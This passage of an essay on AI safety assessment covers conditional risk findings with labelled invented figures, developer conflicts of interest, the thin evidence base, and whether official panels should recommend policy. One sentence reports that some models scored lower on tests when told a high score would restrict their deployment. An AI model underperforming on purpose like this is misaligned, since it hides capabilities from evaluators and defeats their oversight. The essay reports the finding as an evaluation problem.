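Suppose a developer writes, "Model X poses a very low risk." With invented numbers, a conditional finding might read:

> We estimate a 1 in 20,000 chance that Model X's own actions will cause at least 1,000 deaths in a year of normal use. The true figure could plausibly be from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. These numbers are our staff's judgment, with no accident record to support them. If you tolerate a chance of 1 in 1,000, the risk is acceptable across the whole range. If you tolerate only 1 in 100,000, our best estimate is five times your limit.

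The first client can go ahead, because no figure in the range would change the decision. The second should hold back for now but might pay for more research, since the risk would be acceptable to it if the true figure were near the bottom of the range. At the best estimate, the switching value is a tolerance of 1 in 20,000.

Clients can also use the rewritten verdict to add up risks, which they can't do with "very low". If companies released 50 models like Model X and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 1 in 400. Someone who would tolerate the risk from Model X alone might not tolerate the combined risk.

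### What transfers to AI

Value judgments are no harder to find in a system card than in an opinion on food packaging, and using a fixed scale for words like "low" would take developers little effort. Other parts of the method work less well because of who makes the assessments and what evidence they have.

Unlike EFSA, which assessed BPA but doesn't sell it, AI developers assess the safety of their own products. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The level of risk a developer says it will tolerate may therefore partly reflect its need to sell the product.

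Outsiders also can't easily check the result. BfR could disagree with EFSA because both had much the same studies. According to the United Nations panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine. Disclosing a value judgment helps readers much less if they don't have the data to work out how a different judgment would have changed the conclusion.

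The probability of an AI catastrophe is also hard to estimate because developers, unlike laboratories that test vaccines, have no long record of failures from which to calculate a rate. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

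The tests can also understate a model's capabilities. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when given information that a high score would restrict their deployment. EFSA did not face this problem with tests on mice.

An estimate like 1 in 20,000 would therefore deserve a low pedigree score, and giving a wide range would be more honest than giving a single figure. Even a rough range would be better than no number, because a developer who releases a model has already decided that the risk is tolerable, and the range would show clients how much risk the developer accepted.

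Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The February report covers research published before December 2025, and major laws typically take years to draft and pass. A conditional finding can last longer than a verdict on one model. For example, a report might find that a model able to guide a novice through making a virus needs much tighter access controls if the tolerated risk is 1 in 100,000. That finding would still be useful after the next release, although someone would have to check whether the new model had that ability.

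AI safety assessments also have no clear client. In Denver, the city council could decide how much weight to give each criterion for choosing police bullets. A system card has to serve customers, regulators, investors and the public, and the two international reports serve dozens of governments. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions about governing AI. Conditional findings would let each government apply its own tolerance for risk. But a model that one country accepts can do harm in another, and no body has authority to set a tolerance for both. Schroeder's proposal to use democratic values is hard to apply without such a body.

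### Should assessors recommend openly?

If waiting is dangerous, assessors may have a duty to tell governments what to do. Developers keep releasing models while governments wait for evidence, so a report that recommends nothing may in practice favour the companies' plans. Many governments would also struggle to turn technical findings into policy on their own. The United Nations panel thinks most countries, including many with advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

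An open recommendation is also easier to challenge than the word "critical" in a list of findings. In the experiments on advocacy, scientists usually lost little credibility by recommending a policy. But those experiments tested individual scientists on subjects such as climate change and gardens, so the results may not apply to an official panel on AI.

The claim that "delay is costly" arguably mixes an empirical finding with a value judgment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a one-year study would settle the question. A safeguard costs $2 billion, and the government would adopt it after the study if the danger proved real. Acting now has a 90 per cent chance of wasting the $2 billion, while waiting has a 10 per cent chance of leaving people unprotected for a year. The two options break even if that year of harm is as bad as losing $18 billion. Assessors can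 report this break-even point, known as the switching value, but they have no special authority to decide whether the deaths or lost freedoms at stake are worse than losing $18 billion.

A recommendation also needs evidence that the remedy works, and there is even less evidence about remedies than about risks. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well current ways of managing AI risks work in practice. A panel could be right that a danger is urgent and still recommend something useless. Governments that disliked the recommendation might then distrust the findings too.

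For an official panel's main report, the case against recommending policies seems stronger than the case for it. Members can still argue for a policy in a separate signed statement that gives their goal and the risk they would tolerate. The panel itself could safely recommend a measure that is best under every level of risk tolerance that governments defend. Mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents may come close to meeting that test, because both cautious and relaxed governments could use the evidence it produced, and they could repeal it if it proved useless. The UN panel plans a brief on how well different AI governance instruments work, which could give later recommendations much better support.
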